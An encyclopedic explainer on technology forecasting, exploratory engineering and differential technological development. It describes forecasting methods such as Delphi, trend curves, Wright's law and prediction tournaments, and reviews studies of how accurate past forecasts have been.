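# Technology forecasting, exploratory engineering and differential technological development: three methods for steering long-term technology

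## What are these three methods, and what are they for?

Technology forecasting, exploratory engineering and differential technological development are methods for answering different questions about technologies that do not exist yet. People use them to decide, years or decades ahead, which research to fund, which dangers to prepare for and, sometimes, which work to delay.

Technology forecasting means using stated methods to estimate when a technology will arrive, or its performance or cost when it does. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report to the United States government, uses a wider definition that also includes a technology's invention and how fast it spreads. Some forecasters question panels of experts, as in the Delphi method, and others extend past trends in cost, as with experience curves.

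Exploratory engineering means designing and analysing devices that nobody can build yet, to learn whether they are possible under known physical law. The American engineer Eric Drexler named it, according to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*. LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* explains that its designs lead to an understanding of what some future factory could produce, whereas designs in ordinary engineering lead to products. Drexler's example, in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), is early rocketry. At the start of the twentieth century physicists already understood rocket propulsion well, but no workshop had the metalworking skill or engineering experience to make a large space vehicle. A careful person could have worked out that such a vehicle would fly, without being able to make one or knowing when anybody would.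 This kind of analysis gives a lower bound on what future technology will be able to do.

Differential technological development (DTD) means hastening technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it, so that they arrive in a safer order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). His former Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes it as changing the relative timing of technologies to make use of their effects on one another.

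DTD is a recommendation that depends on the estimates produced by forecasting and exploratory engineering. To put a defence in place ahead of a danger, people need some reason to think the danger is possible and some idea of how long they have to prepare.

### An example: encryption and quantum computers

Public-key encryption protects websites, payments and software updates. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful length of time. ITPro's *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* (2026) traces the present worry about this encryption to 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor published a paper on how a quantum computer could break it. A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of physical systems. None large enough to break this encryption existed in 1994, and none exists now.

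Shor's paper was mathematics, and he did not describe it as exploratory engineering, but it served much the same purpose because it showed what a machine could do before anyone could build one. Later work is closer to engineering in the usual sense, since it estimates how large the machine would have to be. In March 2026, ITPro reports, researchers at Google found that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) would be enough to break the encryption behind Bitcoin. Another study that month suggested that as few as 10,000 might one day be enough to break strong encryption, though neither estimate is a forecast of when such a machine will exist.

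Planners use forecasts to estimate when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist. The longest-running survey of experts on this question is by Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of evolutionQ, a company that works on security against quantum computers. Each expert picks a range of likelihood for several periods, from 5 to 30 years. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) reported that the average chance of such a machine within ten years was about 19% using the low end of each range and about 34% using the high end. The next edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2026), appeared in March 2026 and surveyed 26 experts. The ten-year figures rose to 28% and 49%, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*.

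These are averages of opinion from a small panel of specialists, and they changed considerably between two editions, so no one can use them to pinpoint a year. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* (2026) reports a similar spread. Some in the industry, including Google, say the machine could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s.

A planner can still act on a forecast this loose, because the preparation takes so long. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Attackers can also copy encrypted data today and keep it until a machine can read it. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years and needs ten years to replace its systems.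 It has to begin twenty years before the first code-breaking machine appears, so if that machine arrives in 2040, the hospital should have begun in 2020.

NIST asked researchers for replacement ciphers in 2016, according to IBM's *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*, and published finished standards in August 2024. The defence exists before the danger, although most organisations have yet to install it. This is an example of DTD in practice, though NIST may not use the term.

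It is also an easy case, because the new ciphers do not help anybody build a quantum computer, so the defence adds little danger of its own. The plan also does not depend on slowing quantum research, so it uses only the half of DTD that speeds up protective technology. Many of the cases that worry Bostrom have neither advantage.

### What "steering" means

Steering technology here means changing how quickly technologies arrive, or in what order, by influencing research and development. The tools include public funding, technical standards, secrecy and moratoriums, which are agreed or imposed temporary halts to a line of research. A foundation that pays for vaccine research steers technology a little, so steering does not require a central authority that decides what humanity will invent.

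The idea of speeding up one kind of technology to reduce the harm from another is older than any of the three methods. Sandberg suggests that the earliest attempt may have been by the followers of Mo Zi, in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and they also developed and spread knowledge of how to defend a city, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

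Ordinary regulators, such as those for aircraft or medicines, examine products that already exist. They can test a product, collect reports of accidents and tighten the rules afterwards. People who try to steer a technology act before there is a product to test, so they have more freedom to change its course but much less evidence about where that course leads.

The boundary between steering research and regulation is not sharp. NIST was steering research when it called for new ciphers in 2016, but its decision to disallow the old ciphers under its standards after 2035 is ordinary regulation. Regulation is also not always the weaker tool. Bostrom accepts that imperfectly enforced rules may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He is concerned with technologies for which a single breach could be fatal.

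There are two main reasons to steer technology over decades. One is the lead time that the encryption example shows. The other is that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as the technologies themselves. Sandberg imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why this could not have happened, and he argues that it would have prevented the great epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. We cannot check such a history, but it illustrates how much good a different order could do.

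### Existential risk and dual use

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A recession in one country is local, and the country can recover. Thinning of the ozone layer affects the whole world, but the world can recover. An existential risk affects all of humanity and allows no recovery. By this standard, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, while an all-out war with the arsenals of the Cold War might have been existential.

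Societies became better at handling epidemics, car accidents and industrial disasters by living through many of them. This trial and error cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. People who take existential risk seriously therefore have to reason about dangers that have never occurred, including dangers from machines that do not exist, which draws them to forecasting and exploratory engineering.

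The size of the risk remains a matter of judgement. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, which he called his subjective opinion. He added that even a chance of about 1% would deserve very serious attention, given the stakes. The case for the methods depends more on this claim than on the 25% estimate.

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. An aeroplane, for example, can carry passengers or bombs. Bostrom describes a less obvious case. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox more deadly. The researchers' results soon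 appeared in the open literature.

Nobody in that laboratory was working on a weapon. DTD therefore has to consider what each piece of work makes easier for other people, including people with quite different aims, rather than simply sort technologies into good and bad.

### Who uses the methods

Military planners were the first large users of technology forecasting. According to the National Research Council, the discipline grew after the Second World War because the US government wanted to identify technologies of military importance. NATO's advisory group on aerospace research later published a survey of the techniques by François Hetman in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*. Many companies took up forecasting during the 1960s and 1970s.

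Civilian governments use technology forecasting as part of foresight, a broader kind of study that helps them set research priorities. UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, lists Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research and Austria's Institute for Technology Assessment among the bodies working in this area. Porter (2010), in *Technology foresight*, counts 13 families of methods and concludes that there is no one way to conduct an effective study.

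Exploratory engineering has had a much smaller following, most of it around Drexler and the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes his ideas on nanotechnology (building devices to atomic precision). The historian McCray (2012) places this circle among Californian enthusiasts who, from the 1970s, rejected limits to growth and took up space colonies, nanotechnology and life extension. There was also interest in Japan, where the Ministry of International Trade and Industry organised a symposium around a visit by Drexler in 1990, according to the Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*.

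The main users of DTD are researchers on existential risk, who have close ties to Drexler's circle. Bostrom's 2002 paper grew out of a talk he gave at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, a connection he also mentions in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. His leading example of a technology that needs a defence in advance was the kind of nanotechnology Drexler had analysed.

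### A short chronology

- **1945.** A committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán writes *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces. It surveys wartime technology and proposes future research. The National Research Council considers it arguably the beginning of modern technology forecasting.
- **1960s.** The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US Air Force, refines the Delphi method. In 1964 RAND publishes a study in which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ask experts which scientific breakthroughs are both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years.
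- **1981–1992.** Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposes protein design as a path to machines that place atoms precisely. The EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* lists the works that follow: *Engines of Creation* for general readers in 1986, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1991 and a technical book in 1992. In that book Drexler, in *Nanosystems*, devotes an appendix to his method, under the name "theoretical applied science".
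- **2002.** Bostrom defines existential risk and proposes DTD in the same paper.
- **2014.** Bostrom returns to DTD and applies it to the timing of advanced artificial intelligence relative to other technologies. Sandberg dates the concept from this work, but the term and its definition are already in the 2002 paper.
- **Today.** Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds interest in DTD strongest in connection with synthetic biology and artificial superintelligence. In October 2026 NIST issues its final roadmap for replacing the ciphers that quantum computers threaten.

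### Two disputed claims

Supporters of these methods often claim that working scientists find them foreign. According to the website Nanotechnology Now, this is because scientists test theories by experiment, engineers apply the theories that have proved most reliable, and analyzing a machine that nobody can build belongs to neither activity. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) provides some evidence of friction. It describes Drexler's Foresight Institute as having struggled for years to win the respect of mainstream researchers, although by then a Nobel laureate in physics was giving the keynote at its conference. But this is one group's experience in one field. Armed forces, companies and ministries have paid for technology forecasts for decades, so the claim may be true of exploratory engineering and much less true of forecasting.

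The other claim is that redirecting or slowing research can lower the long-run risk to society. Redirecting research helps only if someone can tell in advance which technologies will reduce risk. Nielsen shares the aim but doubts that DTD is defined well enough to settle this for new technologies. Slowing research is more contentious. A delay can give time to prepare a defence, as it would for encryption, but a general delay also holds up the defence and prolongs existing dangers.

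## How do technology forecasters arrive at a forecast?

Most technology forecasts start from expert judgement or records of past progress. Forecasters have many techniques for turning these into a date, a cost or a probability, and each works only under certain assumptions.

A forecaster first has to decide which event to forecast. Hetman reproduces a scale that runs from new scientific knowledge, through a laboratory demonstration, a full-scale prototype and first operational use, to wide adoption and its social consequences. A date for "fusion power" could refer to any of these stages, which could be decades apart.

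### How forecasting became a discipline

Companies began to need forecasts when they took over research from individual inventors. In *Technology & the Future*, a course reader for engineering students at Delft, Mulder reports that the number of industrial researchers in the United States rose from 8,000 in 1920 to about 42,000 in 1938. Companies had to choose among many lines of research and could no longer rely on one expert's opinion.

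*Toward New Horizons*, the report of von Kármán's committee, covered the technical prospects of jet aircraft, and Mulder notes that it also proposed how the air force should be organised after the war. According to the National Research Council, when a group makes a forecast in open discussion, a forceful member can sway the others, irrelevant information can affect the result, and people tend to conform.

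Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method to avoid these problems. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) says the method aims to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. The experiment it reports took place about ten years before the paper was published, according to *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968). Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut a country's munitions output by a set amount. At first the highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest, but after five questionnaires it was about three times the lowest.

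*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* traces much of the early interest in studying the future to work in the mid-1960s at RAND and at the American company TRW, where 27 technologists listed about 400 likely events. In 1967 Erich Jantsch surveyed forecasting techniques for the OECD, an organisation of industrialised countries. Ten years later, Hetman counted dozens of techniques, or hundreds counting variants, which he attributed partly to research teams modifying techniques and renaming them. Japan's government held its first national Delphi survey in 1971 and has repeated it about every five years, with experts from many fields of science.

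Critics in the 1960s objected that forecasters treated technology as if it developed on its own and seldom asked whether people would want the result. This led to technology assessment, which studies how a technology affects society and how to influence the technology's development. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, which produced some 500 publications before Congress closed it in 1995 during a round of spending cuts. Porter says one reason given for the closure was that the office's studies took too long to fit the pace of legislation.

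### A Delphi study, round by round

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) names three basic features of the Delphi method. The organisers keep the answers anonymous, send the group a summary of its answers between rounds, and express the group's opinion as a statistic, such as the median.

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, applied the method to the next 50 years. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of these were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war, each received four questionnaires about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs worked as follows:

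1. The experts suggested breakthroughs, and the organisers merged the suggestions into a list of 49 items.
2. For each item, the experts gave the probability that it would happen in each of several periods. The organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance. They then took the median of these years and the range that held the middle half of the panel. For reliable weather forecasts the median was 1975 and the range was 1972 to 1988. The organisers counted this as a consensus, along with their results for nine other items.
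3. The organisers announced the points of consensus and invited objections. They also chose 17 of the disputed items, reworded some of them, and asked experts with unusual estimates for their reasons.
4. The experts saw the majority view and the reasons of the minority, and then gave a final estimate. On the chemical control of hereditary defects, for example, a minority expected a long delay because doctors would first have to learn to grow embryos outside the womb.

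The table gives the median year for two of the disputed items, with the range of the middle half of the panel in brackets.

| Item | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The panel's answers moved closer together on both items, but persuasion among the experts was not the only likely reason. Gordon and Helmer suspected that clearer wording had also narrowed the ranges, and the panel's membership changed between rounds.

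*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes another version of the method, in which people whose answers fall outside the middle half must defend or reconsider them. In Brown's version, experts also rate their own competence on each question.

Relying on a Delphi forecast means assuming that the experts know something useful about the question, and that exchanging reasons makes their answers more accurate as well as more alike. Brown reports that in a small RAND experiment with almanac questions, feedback brought the answers closer together without making them more accurate, although Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in a separate test of business forecasting. Sackman (1974) went further in *Delphi Assessment*, calling the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

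### Extending a trend

In trend extrapolation, the forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of something like cost or speed, then extends it to estimate the value in a future year or the year in which the technology will reach some threshold. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 40% a year. Steady percentage growth like this is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

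The measurements must mean the same thing over the whole period. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives electricity as a favourable example, because a kilowatt-hour doesn't change. Television sets are harder to compare over time, because a new set is much better than an old one. The forecaster also assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue to drive it.

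Steady percentage growth cannot continue if there is a ceiling, as there is for a product's share of its market. Forecasters then use an S-curve, which rises slowly, speeds up and levels off. In the Fisher–Pry model, the ratio of the new technology's market share to the old one's grows by a constant factor each year:

f / (1 − f) = e^(k(t − h))

Here f is the new technology's share, t is the year, h is the year in which the share reaches one half, and k sets the speed. If a new kind of engine goes from 10% to 20% of sales in four years, the ratio f/(1 − f) rises from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. If the ratio keeps growing at that rate, the engine will reach half of sales about seven years after it reached 20%, and 90% about 18 years after. The Gompertz curve is an alternative when the approach to the ceiling is slower than the initial rise.

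A forecaster who uses an S-curve has to know where its ceiling is. Market share cannot exceed 100%, but the ceiling for a measure such as battery capacity is much less obvious. Early data do little to reveal it, because the first part of an S-curve looks almost the same as unlimited exponential growth.

### The experience curve

An experience curve relates cost to the amount that people have produced. Theodore Paul Wright introduced the idea in 1936 in a study of aeroplane costs. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, as workers gained experience and used better tools. Later forecasters applied the same relationship to technologies whose designs change. Its usual form, also known as Wright's law, is:

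C = a × Q^(−b)

C is the cost of one unit, Q is the number of units produced so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly cost falls with experience. Each time Q doubles, cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. A device that costs $100 after 1,000 units would cost $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000.

If cumulative output grows by 30% a year, cost is multiplied each year by 1.3^(−0.32), or about 0.92, so it falls by about 8% a year. Cost therefore declines exponentially over time, just as in Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) credits Devendra Sahal with pointing this out in 1979. In the paper's data on 51 products and technologies, cumulative output generally followed a fairly smooth exponential trend, which makes it hard to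 tell whether experience or time is the better predictor of cost.

The difference matters to a government considering a subsidy. If the subsidy raised the growth of cumulative output from 30% to 60% a year, Wright's law would imply that cost falls by about 14% a year, while a simple time trend would still imply 8%.

But the 14% figure is only useful if more production causes lower costs. The causation may also run the other way, since a lower price usually leads people to buy more. Or growing production may lead firms to expect larger future sales and so spend more on research, which reduces the cost. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee, who found large improvements in technologies that had seen little production. And to forecast the cost in a particular year, the forecaster needs a separate forecast of production.

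### Putting an error band around a trend

A trend line gives a single cost for each future year, but a planner also needs to know how far the actual cost might be from it. Farmer and Lafond answer this by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, and μ, the drift, is the average yearly change in y, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The last term, n(t), is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so the effect of a shock persists. In an ordinary trend-line model, a shock is temporary and the forecaster expects cost to return to the line.

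To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value of y and adds τ times the average yearly change in the past data. If that average comes from m yearly changes, the expected squared error of the forecast is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from the future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second, τ²/m, arises because the forecaster can only estimate the drift, and a small error in that yearly rate adds up over the years of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift is the larger source of error.

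This formula treats the shocks as independent, but in real data good years tend to follow good years, which makes the band wider. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this effect and set its value by hindcasting. They made more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date, and compared them with what happened.

Their worked example is the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. The data covered 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. For 2030, their model gives a median price of about $0.15 per watt, with a two-standard-deviation band from about $0.02 to $1.20. The model puts the probability that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. If the shocks were independent, that probability would be about 1%.

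The method assumes that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in their drift and the size of their shocks. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because the data showed no significant improvement. So their error bands apply only to technologies that are already getting cheaper, and cannot be used to predict whether a new technology will get cheaper.

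### Scenarios

A scenario is a story about one possible future. Herman Kahn developed scenarios as a formal method at RAND early in the Cold War, while studying nuclear deterrence. He often began with a future that contained no surprises and then changed it, because he thought such a future was unlikely.

Scenario writers start with the forces they think will shape events, such as prices, politics and the needs of users, and work out how these might interact. They usually produce several scenarios so that an organisation can test its plans against each. In 1998, for example, the US National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites, began a project that produced five scenarios for the world of 2020. In one, which Porter describes, mutating viruses reduce trade and people rely on information networks instead of physical contact. The agency used the scenarios to think about what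 intelligence it would need, so it did not have to say how likely each was. The main assumption is that the writers have thought of the possibilities that matter.

### Working back from a goal

The techniques described so far are mostly exploratory, meaning that forecasters start from the present and ask what will or could happen. In normative forecasting, they start from a goal and ask what would have to happen to reach it. Hetman credits Jantsch's survey with this classification.

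Backcasting is the simplest normative technique. Planners describe a desired situation at a future date and work back to the present, identifying the inventions, investments and decisions needed. A technology roadmap sets out such steps in order, often with dates and targets. The US Department of Energy, for example, worked with industry on eight roadmaps that ran to 2020. Any organisation that still uses the old ciphers needs to work back in a similar way from NIST's 2035 deadline for them.

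A roadmap is based on the assumption that the goal is achievable and that the people involved will do their part. It can also be partly self-fulfilling, because suppliers who expect a technology in a certain year may prepare for it. A date on a roadmap is therefore partly a commitment, and someone who reads it as a neutral prediction may be too confident in it.

### Prediction tournaments and markets

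In a prediction tournament, many people give probabilities for the same set of questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. Each question needs a deadline and a clear rule for deciding the result. "Will batteries improve soon?" is too vague to score, so the organisers might instead ask whether the average price of a battery pack will be below $80 per kilowatt-hour in 2028, according to a named index.

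A common scoring rule is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. The rule rewards honesty, because if she believes the chance is 70%, she expects an average score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain the event will happen.

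The organisers can then combine the forecasts, often giving more weight to people with better past scores. This assumes that skill on earlier questions carries over to new ones. This assumption is harder to check for questions about the distant future, because nobody can score the answers for decades.

A prediction market rewards accurate forecasts with money or points instead of a score. Participants trade a contract that pays out if an event happens, and observers read its price as the event's probability. The National Research Council notes that the forecast updates as soon as somebody trades on new information, whereas a Delphi study needs an organiser to run another round.

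### How people forecast AI in 2025 and 2026

Current forecasts of AI also use expert judgement and past trends. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts about AI. It also puts questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute repeats the survey mainly to track how opinion changes as AI develops, whereas experts in a Delphi study answer again after seeing the group's views.

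Experts' answers to a survey depend heavily on how the organisers define the event. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer asked about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and they specified that comprehension meant only the ability to respond to printed questions in English, possibly with diagrams. Surveys about "human-level AI" need a similar definition, and two surveys with different definitions can produce very different dates even when the experts don't disagree.

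The best-known trend extrapolation uses the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published the method in 2025. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI models attempt them. Models tend to fail more often on longer tasks. For each model, the researchers fit a curve to its success rate and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. They then plot the horizons against release dates and calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

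Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when a model will manage tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. The horizon must double about 3.4 times. That will take a little over a year if it doubles every four months, or about two years if it doubles every seven. The forecast depends heavily on which past years the forecaster uses to estimate the doubling time.

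The forecaster also has to assume that the test tasks resemble the work in question. A model that completes well-specified programming tasks may do worse on a project with unclear goals, and a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. Once a model completes almost all the test tasks, researchers can no longer measure its horizon accurately, and they need longer tasks before they can extend the trend.

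## How accurate have technology forecasts been?

Researchers who check old technology forecasts report success rates from 14% to more than 80%. Much of the difference comes from what the forecasters predicted and how the researchers scored the forecasts. It is easier to predict correctly that a device will exist by 2020 than to predict the year it will appear.

### Lists of future inventions

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the specific field made no difference. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to steer technologies because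 of their effects.

In 1967 Herman Kahn, who had developed scenarios at RAND, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate the forecasts on a five-point scale, on which 1 was a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 was a good one that had come true, and 5 was a baffling one. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard.

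The panel gave some of its best ratings to forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellites that broadcast directly to homes, and some of its worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in the other fields. He attributes this to computing already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

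Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. The wording is ambiguous, and elsewhere in the book they deny that they are trying to predict the future. But they also list separately 25 "less likely" innovations, some of which they would have backed at odds of five to one, or about 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

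The economist John Kay reached a similar view of the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argues that someone who extrapolated the pace of progress in 1966 would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. He also points out that automated grocery stores had become technically feasible by 1998, but people did not want them. A forecaster who correctly predicts what engineers will be able to build can therefore still be wrong about what people will use.

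### Getting the year right

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether forecasters got the timing right. It counted a forecast as a success if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon before or after the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013.

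By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 to 20 years ahead did. These figures understate the drop in accuracy, because the rule allows a larger error for more distant forecasts. A prediction made in 2000 for 2020 would have succeeded if the event had happened at any time from 2014 to 2026. The study excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

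The researchers examined nine attributes of the forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The work grew out of a study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. In that study, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than expert opinion did. This comparison may overstate the advantage of trend methods, because forecasters can use them only where good records exist, and those cases may be easier to forecast.

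Fye and colleagues also found that events happened earlier than predicted about as often as later, so a planner cannot correct a typical forecast by adding or subtracting a few years. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, but the researchers could not tell why from the data.

### Military forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead

Kott and Perconti (2018) report a much more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The average grade was 0.76.

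Forecasts about information, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The lowest-scoring category, at 0.50, was weapons fired at targets in direct view, which included lasers and electromagnetic guns.

Different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between Kott and Perconti's 76% and the 14% of Fye and colleagues. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if any advanced country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use by 2020. If a 1996 forecast said that a certain weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, they would have scored the forecast as entirely true. Fye and colleagues would have scored it as a failure, because their rule required the weapon to appear between about 2013 and 2027.

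Other choices also helped the forecasters. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess, and gave partial credit for forecasts that were only partly right. The graders worked at least two years before the deadline, so they had to judge some systems that were still in development. Kott was chief scientist and Perconti was director of the army's own research laboratory, which depends on long-range planning. The result still has some value, because the forecasts did point towards real lines of development, and the greater accuracy of forecasts about information technology matches what Albright found with different forecasts and graders.

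### What the studies cannot show

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasts of ten years or more for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust its own forecasts. He concluded that we can learn very little from them, mainly because so few can be scored properly.

Many forecasts are too vague to check. In Gordon and Helmer's 1964 Delphi study, for example, participants agreed that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can say whether this came true without knowing how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but researchers could not find a figure for exactly that year.

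Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time has a good record if they gave each one a 50% chance, but a very poor record if they gave each one a 90% chance.

Another gap is the lack of a baseline, the score that a simple method or an uninformed person would have achieved on the same questions. Kott and Perconti describe a study of 18 scenarios for mental health care, which experts had judged likely or unlikely in 1981. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 judgements (72%) were right. This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about one time in 20, and someone who knew a little about mental health care would presumably do better than chance.

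Forecasters may be lenient when they grade themselves. Hinesight, a futurist's blog, reports that its author, his colleagues and another futurist judged about 67% of their own forecasts correct, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. The blog contrasts these figures with the results from Albright's panel. The forecasts were different, so the gap does not prove that anyone was too generous, but independent graders are preferable.

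People also remember good forecasts better than bad ones. In 2014 the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 forecasts for the world 50 years later, although Kott and Perconti know of no systematic attempt to score them. None of these scores counts the important technologies that nobody forecast, which is just as serious a problem for a planner, because a list of predictions can score well and still omit the most important invention.

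A later study partly answers Muehlhauser's doubts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored probabilities that experts and educated non-specialists had given in 1988 and 1997. They had estimated how likely countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, or have their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

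Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a forecaster had rated a country where the event happened as riskier than one where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and other forecasters scored 0.89. Specialists had no such advantage in forecasts about borders.

This is good evidence that some things are predictable 25 years ahead. But the researchers deliberately chose slow-changing subjects, and they accept that many questions may have been easy, since Pakistan was obviously more likely to build a bomb than Ireland. The samples were small and the forecasters were rushed. The measure also depends only on the order in which forecasters ranked the countries, so a person could score 1 while giving probabilities that were all far too high.

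### The record of cost curves

Forecasts of cost avoid many of these problems, because a price is a number and researchers can test a method by hindcasting. In their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond used only six years of prices to make each forecast, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as their random-walk model predicted. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although few price records were long enough to test this well.

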